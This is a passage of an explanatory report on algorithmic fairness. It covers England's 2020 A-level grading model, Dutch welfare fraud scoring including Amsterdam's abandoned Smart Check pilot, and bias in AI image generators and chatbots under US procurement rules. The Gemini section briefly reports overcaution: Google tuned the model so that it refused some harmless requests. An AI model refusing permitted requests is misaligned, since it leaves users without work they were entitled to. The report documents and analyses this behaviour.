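Critics focused on the gain for independent (fee-charging) schools. Class size probably explains much of it, because these schools tend to teach smaller classes than the colleges do. But relative to their 2019 results, comprehensives gained almost as much as independent schools (10% compared with 11%), and the colleges had the strongest complaint.

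The figures on social background seem to contradict each other. The table shows how the share of entries graded C or above changed compared with teachers' grades, from Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020), and compared with 2019, from Ofqual.

| Pupils' socioeconomic status | Compared with teachers' grades | Compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −10.4 points | +2.0 points |
| Medium | −9.5 points | +1.0 points |
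| High | −8.3 points | +0.7 points |

Poorer pupils' results fell most relative to their teachers' assessments but rose most relative to the previous year's results. Ofqual's explanation for the falls, quoted in Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020), was that teachers have less room to be generous to pupils who usually get high grades. At A and A*, the model reduced better-off pupils' results more, according to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020). Ofqual concluded that the process had not introduced bias, because each group's results had changed about as much as they do in a normal year.

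### Why the averages looked acceptable

Ofqual's equality analysis could not detect errors that cancelled out within a group. If the boards had shuffled grades at random among pupils of the same background in each school, every group's average would have stayed the same. Leila was at a disadvantage because she was much better than her school's past pupils, which a table of results by sex, ethnicity or income would not show.

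Ofqual tested the model's accuracy by running it on 2019, when pupils had sat exams, and comparing its grades with the real ones. It gave the right grade 68% of the time in history, 61% in maths, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. The low figures are partly due to small classes, for which the boards would have relied on teachers. But the tests assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly, so they overstate the model's accuracy. Even at 65% accuracy per subject, the model would get all three grades right for only about 27% of pupils taking three subjects, if the errors were independent.

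Ofqual replied that ordinary marking is about as unreliable, since examiners often disagree about which grade a piece of work deserves. That is a reasonable defence of the grades' average accuracy, but an examiner who gives the wrong grade has at least read the pupil's answers, and the pupil can ask for a review. In 2020 pupils could not appeal against their teachers' rankings, and schools could challenge results only on narrow grounds, such as wrong data.

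### From Scotland's reversal to England's

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* reports that all four UK nations used models that combined teachers' judgements with past results. Scotland published its results first, on 4 August. Its model cut the pass rate in Highers, Scotland's university-entrance exams, by 15.2 percentage points in the most deprived areas and 6.9 in the least deprived. The Scottish government restored the teachers' grades on 11 August, after a week of protest.

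That evening Williamson promised that English pupils could appeal using mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. By then pupils were protesting outside the education department in London. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old Londoner, threatened to sue Ofqual with help from the campaign group Foxglove. His lawyers argued that the law required grades to reflect a pupil's own knowledge and skills, and that the model broke data protection rules.

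On 17 August, without a court ruling, Ofqual told the exam boards to reissue every A-level result, using the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. About 68% of candidates went up in at least one subject, according to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021). The model had kept national results close to those of earlier years, as the education secretary had asked, but the prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm".

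### University places and later grades

Universities had made more offers than they had places, expecting some applicants to miss their grades. After the reversal, the admissions service UCAS estimated that about 15,000 pupils rejected by their first-choice university now met its conditions. The government lifted its cap on student numbers and funded more places in medicine. Some popular courses still filled up, and their universities asked applicants to wait until 2021, which left fewer places for that year's pupils.

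The government cancelled exams again in 2021, and Williamson said he would trust "teachers rather than algorithms". Teachers graded pupils on evidence such as mock exams and coursework. Exam boards checked samples, but no model adjusted the results. When exams returned in 2022, Ofqual aimed for grades about midway between those of 2019 and 2021. In 2023 it brought them back close to the 2019 level.

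| Year | Basis for grades | Share at A or A* in England |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020 | Teacher's or model's grade, whichever was higher | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers' grades | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams, with generous boundaries | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams, with boundaries close to 2019's | 26.5% |

If the pupils of 2021 and 2023 were equally good, about 18 of every 100 entries would have got an A or A* in 2021 but a lower grade in 2023. Employers comparing CVs from the two years are unlikely to adjust for the difference.

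The 2020 reversal most helped pupils whose schools had graded generously. Ofqual's interviews with teachers showed that some schools had adjusted their grades to match past results, as the model would have done, while others had not. Pupils at schools that had made this adjustment gained less from the reversal and competed for university places with pupils whose schools had graded more generously.

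Differences between social groups were smaller. Education Business' *Poorer pupils not disadvantaged by exam outcomes* (2020) reports Ofqual's finding that the model's grades would have matched the usual relationship between background and results slightly better than the final grades did. Ofqual found no systemic disadvantage under either set of grades. These comparisons are again between groups, so they cannot show what happened to a strong pupil with a strict teacher.

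In 2021, about 70% of entries from independent schools got an A or A*, compared with 39% from comprehensives. The gap had grown from 24 percentage points in 2019 to 31. Generous grading may explain some of the increase, but independent schools had also generally kept up more teaching during the lockdowns.

### Consistency or justice to the pupil

The case for consistency is stronger than the protesters acknowledged. Pupils from different years compete for the same jobs and university places, so a sudden rise in grades is unfair to those who took exams earlier or later. Ofqual also wanted to prevent pupils in the same year from getting different grades because some teachers were more generous than others, and the reissued grades brought those differences back.

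On the other side, an A-level certificate is supposed to record what one person can do, and Leila's grade was limited by the work of 60 people she may never have met. The Wisconsin justices had accepted a risk score based on group data partly because a judge would weigh it with other evidence about the defendant, but nobody did that for Leila. Keeping the national totals steady can also deprive someone like her of a university place, while higher grades spread a smaller loss over many people.

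This is a good reason to override the model where it sharply contradicted a teacher, but a weaker reason to abandon it for everyone. Ofqual could have had people review the roughly 25,000 entries that were due to fall by two grades or more. That would have been a lot of work for one summer and would not have helped Leila, who lost only one grade, but it would have caught many of the worst cases before results day.

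In July 2020, Parliament's education committee warned that the system could be unfair to disadvantaged pupils. It asked Ofqual to publish the model before the results, but Ofqual published the full details on results day. In September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the committee that it had been a fundamental mistake to believe the public would accept grades produced in this way. He also said that Ofqual had first advised ministers to hold exams with social distancing.

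Independent scrutiny also came late. Shortly before results day, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), which oversees official statistics, said that regulating how public bodies use models was not its role. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked it for a review on 14 August. The review, published in March 2021, concluded that it would always have been extremely difficult to win public confidence in grades set by a model, and criticised the limited use of outside technical experts. In its announcement, *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, the regulator warned that public bodies had become less willing to use statistical models for fear of a similar backlash.

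## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands: from scandal to Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a model to screen benefit applications for fraud. It kept working on the model even after a scandal over another fraud-detection system brought down the Dutch government. Officials wanted to show that a city could score people fairly. They chose a fairness measure, consulted welfare recipients and tested for bias, but the city abandoned the model after a live trial in 2023 went badly.

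### What earlier systems had made unacceptable

During the 2010s the Dutch government worried about fraud in childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) reports that from 2013 the tax authorities used an algorithm to help select parents for investigation, and that it counted "non-Dutch nationality" as a risk. Over six years the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials demanded money back from people who had made a small mistake or none at all, which pushed some families into poverty. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

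It is unclear how much the algorithm contributed to the scandal, because officials also chose whom to investigate in other ways, and policy set the harsh penalties. But the scandal made it very hard for a Dutch welfare office to defend treating nationality as a sign of fraud. Other parts of the government were slower to change. Amnesty reports that the foreign ministry still uses nationality to score visa applications.

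A court ruling on another system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication"), made secrecy a legal problem. SyRI let public bodies combine their records on residents and look for signs of benefit or tax fraud, such as a couple who lived together but had registered at different addresses. It gave points for each sign and reported anyone whose total passed a cut-off. The state had used it only in neighbourhoods it labelled problem districts.

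In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion. But the state kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour, and it had no duty to tell people that SyRI had reported them. The judges saw a risk that SyRI was picking out people who were poor or had an immigrant background. Without details of the model, they could not tell whether the safeguards against this worked.

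The American Society of International Law reports that Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, called the ruling a "clear victory" for critics of digital welfare systems. The victory was narrower than that suggests. The judges did not object in principle to using a risk model to look for fraud, so a city willing to publish its model could still try.

Leaving out nationality was not enough to make Rotterdam's model fair. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to rank welfare recipients by fraud risk, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model and found 315 inputs, including age, sex and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 concerned language. To isolate their effect, the reporters scored everyone in the training data twice, once as if they spoke poor Dutch and once as if they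 spoke it well. People were 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk when scored as poor Dutch speakers.

These figures compare how often the model flagged people, not how often it was wrong. Lighthouse did not have the results of the investigations, so it could not tell whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. The city's own evaluation is more damaging, because it found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks had found some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If "50% more accurate" means 50% more breaches per check, the model would have found breaches in about 32% of cases, and about two-thirds of the people it selected would have broken no rules.

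The Pulitzer Center's feature says that Lighthouse's 2023 investigation forced Rotterdam to suspend the system, but Lighthouse itself reported that the city had suspended it in mid-2021. Rotterdam said its own tests had found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the variables four times. It also acknowledged that language had been an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

### How Smart Check worked

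When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can send it to investigators. They may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home without warning, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told reporters that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

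The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to replace the caseworker's initial review. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. One internal document projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality, age and postcode, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate contribution to the score for most variables and adds them up, so a caseworker could see what raised a particular score. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case deserved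 investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it was learning to predict what Amsterdam's staff had considered worth investigating, which is different from fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted the labels from these investigations were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could learn the same bias through variables other than nationality.

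### Which mistakes to share equally

Published figures for the first version show how much the judgment of its fairness depends on the measure used. Here, "wrongly flagged" means that the model flagged an applicant whose application did not deserve investigation.

| | How to calculate it | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | all flagged ÷ everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
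| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all who did not deserve investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The model disfavoured Dutch applicants by false discovery rate, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. But it flagged non-Dutch applicants so much more often that a larger share of them were wrongly flagged. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, and a third of those flags (177) were wrong. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, and about 40% of those flags (137) were wrong.

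Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on how efficiently the model predicts.

News coverage sometimes confuses the false positive share with the false positive rate. Lighthouse reports that non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected, which matches the false positive share (17.68 ÷ 13.70 = 1.29). The false positive rate shows a larger gap: among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants.

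Equalising the shares would not have closed that second gap. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in this data deserved investigation. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, matching the Dutch share, those mistakes would all have fallen on the 40% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order. Their false positive rate would have been 34%, against 26% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to hide might reasonably object that equal shares did not protect her as an individual.

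The two measures are nearly the same for ordinary applicants, because far fewer of them deserve investigation. If 10% of one group and 5% of another deserved it, equal false positive shares would put the groups' false positive rates within about 6% of each other. The share is also easier to measure, because a city needs only the results of the investigations it carried out. To calculate the rate, the city would also need to know how many of the people it never investigated had applications in order.

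### Reweighting the past

The city tested the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found the opposite biases, against Dutch applicants and women.

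To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the files contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 Western applicants, 45 of whom did. The city could give these cases the following weights.

| | Cases | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, deserved investigation | 60 | 0.875 | 52.5 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.19 | 47.5 |
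| Western, deserved investigation | 45 | 1.17 | 52.5 |
| Western, did not | 55 | 0.86 | 47.5 |

After weighting, both groups appear to deserve investigation equally often, so the model is less likely to treat a trait as suspicious just because it is more common among non-Western applicants. The numbers in the table are invented, but the city adjusted its weights in the same directions.

This worked in tests. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at spotting applications that deserved a closer look. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, took the results as permission to continue.

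But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as one would expect when groups have different base rates. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city missed this side effect, and a spokesperson later confirmed that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might make the model fairer to migrants on average but still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. If people are divided into enough subgroups, some groups will always be too small to test.

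### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on real applications, nearly 1,600 by the Pulitzer Center's count, and the pattern of bias reversed. This time, a flag could lead to an investigation.

| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
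| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main task. Lighthouse found that investigations increased, while the share that found something stayed almost the same as under caseworkers.

The city gives a more favorable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that false positives fell and that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is probably more reliable on performance, because it is based on counts the city supplied and agrees with what the project's staff told reporters. Lighthouse also reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers from an earlier period, when the applicants were different.

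### Why the results changed

The rise in investigations probably came from the training data. More than half of the cases in it deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on so many bad cases will score ordinary ones too high. Suppose exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation and 7% of live applications did. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Among live applications, the odds fall to 1.27 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93), or about 0.1, which is a chance of roughly 9%. The city's threshold of 0.56 seemed to select only people who more likely than not deserved investigation, when their chance could be as low as 9%. Lighthouse points out that the city could have solved this easily by raising the threshold.

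The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 women and 800 men, wrongly flagging 88 women and 72 men would be a gap of 22%. A gap at least that large would appear almost one time in five even if the model treated both sexes identically. With twice as many wrong flags, it would appear by chance only about one time in 20. This uncertainty makes the city's word "inconclusive" more reasonable than it first sounds.

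The weights may also have overcorrected. The city set them using people its staff had already chosen to investigate, who are not typical applicants. If non-Western applicants looked riskier in those files partly because of how staff had selected them, weights strong enough to cancel the difference in the files would be too strong for applicants in general. This could explain the reversal by nationality but not the one by sex, since the city did not reweight by sex and its tests had still shown more mistakes against men. Alternatively, the mix of applicants may have changed between 2021 and 2023.

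The investigators may also have contributed to the pattern. They decided which flags were mistakes, so if they were more lenient with women and Dutch applicants, they would record more mistakes for those groups regardless of who or what flagged them. That would fit the results for both the caseworkers and the pilot, but not the earlier tests.

Outsiders cannot easily choose between these explanations. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse still got much more access than Northpointe or Meta gave anyone. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. The totals also covered only one characteristic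 at a time, so Lighthouse could not use them to test de Zwart's worry about migrant women.

### Back to the caseworkers

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, but said the total was uncertain because existing staff had done much of the work.

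Caseworkers went back to screening applications by themselves, although the city's own test had found that they were biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said this was "a bit like no decision", because the old process had many of the same faults. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

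Their complaint is fair, but it does not show that the city should have kept the model. Smart Check's risks were supposed to be justified by fewer needless investigations, but in the pilot it caused more of them. The stronger criticism is that the city measured a bias in its own staff but did much less about it than about the bias in the software. In a draft letter to the council, the City of Amsterdam promises to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and unintentional mistakes. That could at least reduce the harm of a wrong suspicion, whether a person or a model raised it.

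### Should a city score welfare applicants at all?

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed Smart Check before the pilot began. It heard the city's plans in late 2021 and advised the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project.

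De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a member, said they had distrusted the plan from the start. When asked about discrimination by caseworkers, she said the council had always maintained that it existed. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to address low benefits, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

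The case for scoring depends on how many needless investigations it can prevent. In round numbers close to Amsterdam's, caseworkers investigate 70 of every 1,000 applications and find a problem in 30, so they investigate 40 people needlessly. Seventy random checks would find only about two of those 30 problems. If a model could find the same 30 in 50 investigations, only 20 people would be investigated needlessly. Even if 12 of those 20 came from one group that makes up half of all applicants, that group would probably be better off than before, when it might have accounted for about 20 of the 40. Returning to caseworkers for the sake of equal shares would then mean more needless investigations for both that group and everyone else.

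This argument is a good one if the model works. In the pilot, the number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem changed little. If the city had investigated 90 people instead of 70 and found problems at the old rate, it would have investigated 51 people without finding a problem, which benefits no one even if the city spreads those investigations evenly.

Amnesty concludes from a survey of 133 academic publications that no amount of testing can make risk profiling systems acceptable. It wants governments to prohibit risk profiling in social security, policing and migration, even when a human makes the final decision. It also wants public bodies to stop now rather than wait for a ban, as van Trigt (2026) reports in *Binnenlands Bestuur*, a Dutch trade publication on public administration. Amnesty argues that because offices have no reliable record of who committed fraud,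 they also train the models on honest mistakes, and then treat people as suspects for resembling those who made them. It adds that leaving out nationality or race does not help much, because inequality affects so many other variables, and that a human check comes too late, because the person has already been singled out.

Amnesty's most persuasive finding is that there is little published evidence that these systems achieve what governments promise. Neither Rotterdam's evaluation nor Amsterdam's pilot supplies any. Its claim that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory is less convincing, because experienced caseworkers also become suspicious of applications that resemble earlier bad ones. Amnesty would still allow checks based on something concrete a person has done, such as failing to declare a bank account, rather than on a prediction.

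Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that reviews government systems, takes a middle position and would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as sex. Smart Check's choice of variables met that standard, though its results might not have.

The wider public is also divided. Global Voices' *Undertones* examined Dutch online discussion after the Rotterdam revelations and found some commenters arguing that "the algorithm is doing its job" and should stay even if it was biased. Others wanted the authorities to stop using discriminatory systems, or at least to publish them. Leon Ingelse, who analysed the comments, noted that the people most affected were largely absent from the debate.

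### What the rules allow

European law restricts welfare scoring without banning it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, with some exceptions. Smart Check fell outside this rule because employees reviewed each flag and made the decision. Human review may not always be enough, however. In the SyRI case, The Hague District Court held that a risk report could significantly affect a person's private life even if nobody acted on it, although it did not decide whether SyRI broke the GDPR's rule.

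The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require public registration of high-risk systems, including those that judge who is eligible for public benefits. This would probably cover a successor to Smart Check. The Act does not set a maximum gap in errors between groups, so a city would still have to choose its own fairness measure. Amnesty wants lawmakers to go further and include systems that follow fixed rules and use no AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, one such system, wrongly accused about 400,000 welfare claimants of misreporting their income.

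Campaigners elsewhere in Europe are using existing law to try to stop similar systems. In 2024, Amnesty and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to halt a score that the family benefits agency uses to choose households for investigation. A low income raises the score, as does working while disabled. The agency published the current formula in January 2026, but the campaigners say openness is not enough. Sweden's social insurance agency shut down its model after journalists exposed disparities and the data protection authority opened an investigation.

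Dutch equal treatment law covers proxies as well as direct discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk based on their language. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, had to file freedom of information requests with ten municipalities for the impact assessments and bias analyses of their algorithms. The group warns that outdated data can do as much harm as a bad formula, for instance if an algorithm refuses someone welfare because of savings she has since spent.

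The public register is meant to reduce the need for such requests. Its entry on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists the system as out of use. But the entry still says that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process does, and it does not mention the pilot's results.

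## AI image generators and chatbots: from adding diversity to requirements of neutrality

Amsterdam could check its fraud model by investigating the people it flagged, but a request for a picture of "a chief executive" has no correct answer to check against. Image generators and chatbots, which turn a written prompt into pictures or text, therefore have no false positive rate. Critics can count who appears in the pictures or which side the answers take, but to judge the result they have to decide what the count should be.

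Suppose a user asks an image generator for 100 pictures of a chief executive. To match the share of women running the 500 largest American companies in 2025, about 11 should show women. Smaller firms and other countries would give different numbers, so someone has to choose which population to match. To represent men and women equally, 50 should show women. If the user had asked for the head of a Fortune 500 company in 1960, historically accurate pictures would all show men, because no woman held such a job then. If the user needs a picture for the careers page of a bank in Nairobi, it should suit that page, but the generator has to guess this from the words "a chief executive".

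Most people ask for only a few pictures. A generator that matched the 11% share of women exactly would still show men in all four of four pictures about 63% of the time (0.89⁴). A screenshot of four male executives is therefore very weak evidence of bias.

### Stereotypes and OpenAI's correction

Larger counts showed that early generators did not match the real world. In Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass used Stable Diffusion, a popular generator, to make 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs. Women made up 3% of the pictured judges, compared with about 34% of real American judges. A generator exaggerates like this if it favours the most typical picture for each prompt, because when two-thirds of judges are men, the most typical judge is always a man.

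OpenAI had acknowledged a similar problem when it introduced its generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, noting that requests for a lawyer mostly produced white men. That July it changed DALL-E 2 to vary the people shown when a prompt described a person without giving race or sex, to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". Matching the world's population is yet another standard, under which half of the chief executives shown would be women and more than half would be Asian.

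OpenAI said users were 12 times more likely to describe the new pictures as including people of diverse backgrounds. This shows that users noticed more variety, but it doesn't show whether the pictures matched any population. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni et al.), published eight months after the change, found that DALL-E 2 still produced white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" and "director". The adjustment may not have covered the way the researchers used the system.

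Engineers have three main ways to change who appears in generated images. The easiest is to rewrite the prompt before the generator receives it, so that "a chief executive" becomes, for example, "a chief executive, Black, female". OpenAI did not describe its technique in July 2022, but users soon found evidence of rewriting. When they asked for a person holding a sign without specifying the text, the sign sometimes had the word "black" or "female" on it.

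Another way is to change the training data. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from DALL-E 2's data and found that this reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. It then reweighted the remaining images to compensate, much as Amsterdam did with its old cases.

Engineers can also fine-tune a trained model by training it further on examples or ratings of good output. If raters prefer output that shows varied groups of people, the model learns to produce it. Fine-tuning is harder to reverse than a rewritten prompt, and nobody can read the resulting rule in plain words.

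### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini generated some pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms when people asked for German soldiers from 1943. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also lists inaccurate pictures of America's Founding Fathers and of US senators from the 1800s. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature.

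The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again that August, at first only for paying customers.

Google's system failed because it applied the standard of an even spread to requests that called for the historical record. "A chief executive" and "a senator in 1850" both leave out race and sex, so a system that adds variety whenever those details are missing will treat them alike. An exception for prompts with dates would cover the senator but not "a Viking" or "a pope".

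### The order on "woke AI"

The Trump administration, which was also withdrawing from disparate impact, cited this kind of picture to support a new standard for the AI models that federal agencies buy. On 23 July 2025 the president signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Trump said at the time that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

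The order covers large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and science, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor can meet that requirement through disclosure, for instance by showing agencies its system prompt, the instructions a model gets before any conversation begins.

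These principles do not specify how a generator should depict a chief executive. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI, which probably covers OpenAI's 2022 adjustment. But without an adjustment, a generator may show chief executives as white men 97% of the time, which is also inaccurate.

A chatbot has a similar difficulty with the question "Why are most chief executives men?" A good answer would weigh career breaks, personal choices and discrimination, and might mention unconscious bias, which the order lists among the concepts that make up DEI. A model could probably mention unconscious bias without manipulating its answer to favour it, but a cautious vendor might leave it out.

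The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued the detailed rules in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every vendor to supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, content filters and bias test results. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and should apply the guidance to image generators where practicable. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

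Unlike Meta's housing settlement, the guidance sets no formula or pass mark. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. New York City's audit law at least requires an independent auditor, although it has no pass mark either.

### How vendors weakened the wording

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, spent much of 2026 trying to turn the principles into a contract clause. Its March draft listed DEI as an "ideological dogma" that AI systems may not be programmed to favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). A contractor that broke the rules could lose the contract and have to pay to remove the system.

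Many contractors resell or build on a model that another company trained. One industry coalition told GSA that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, a data analysis company, said that holding it responsible for every aspect of somebody else's model would be irrational, and asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

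According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the version GSA issued at the end of September drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to the principles. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first. But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define, and may suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Vendors therefore have a lighter duty but less protection if an official dislikes an answer.

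Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it showed how unworkable the requirement had been (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that governments should test for bias but worried that officials could call any content they disliked "ideological".

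The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. On 20 October, the Pentagon separately told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them template contract language, which they may adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

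### How companies test for political balance

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, both published tests in late 2025. They define bias differently.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that used about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Angrily liberal prompts biased the answers more than angrily conservative ones did.

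OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any political bias. As with Amsterdam's wrongly flagged applicants, the choice of denominator matters, because this is a share of all responses and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether six models give both political sides equal help. Researchers sent the models 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as one request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Scores ranged from 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

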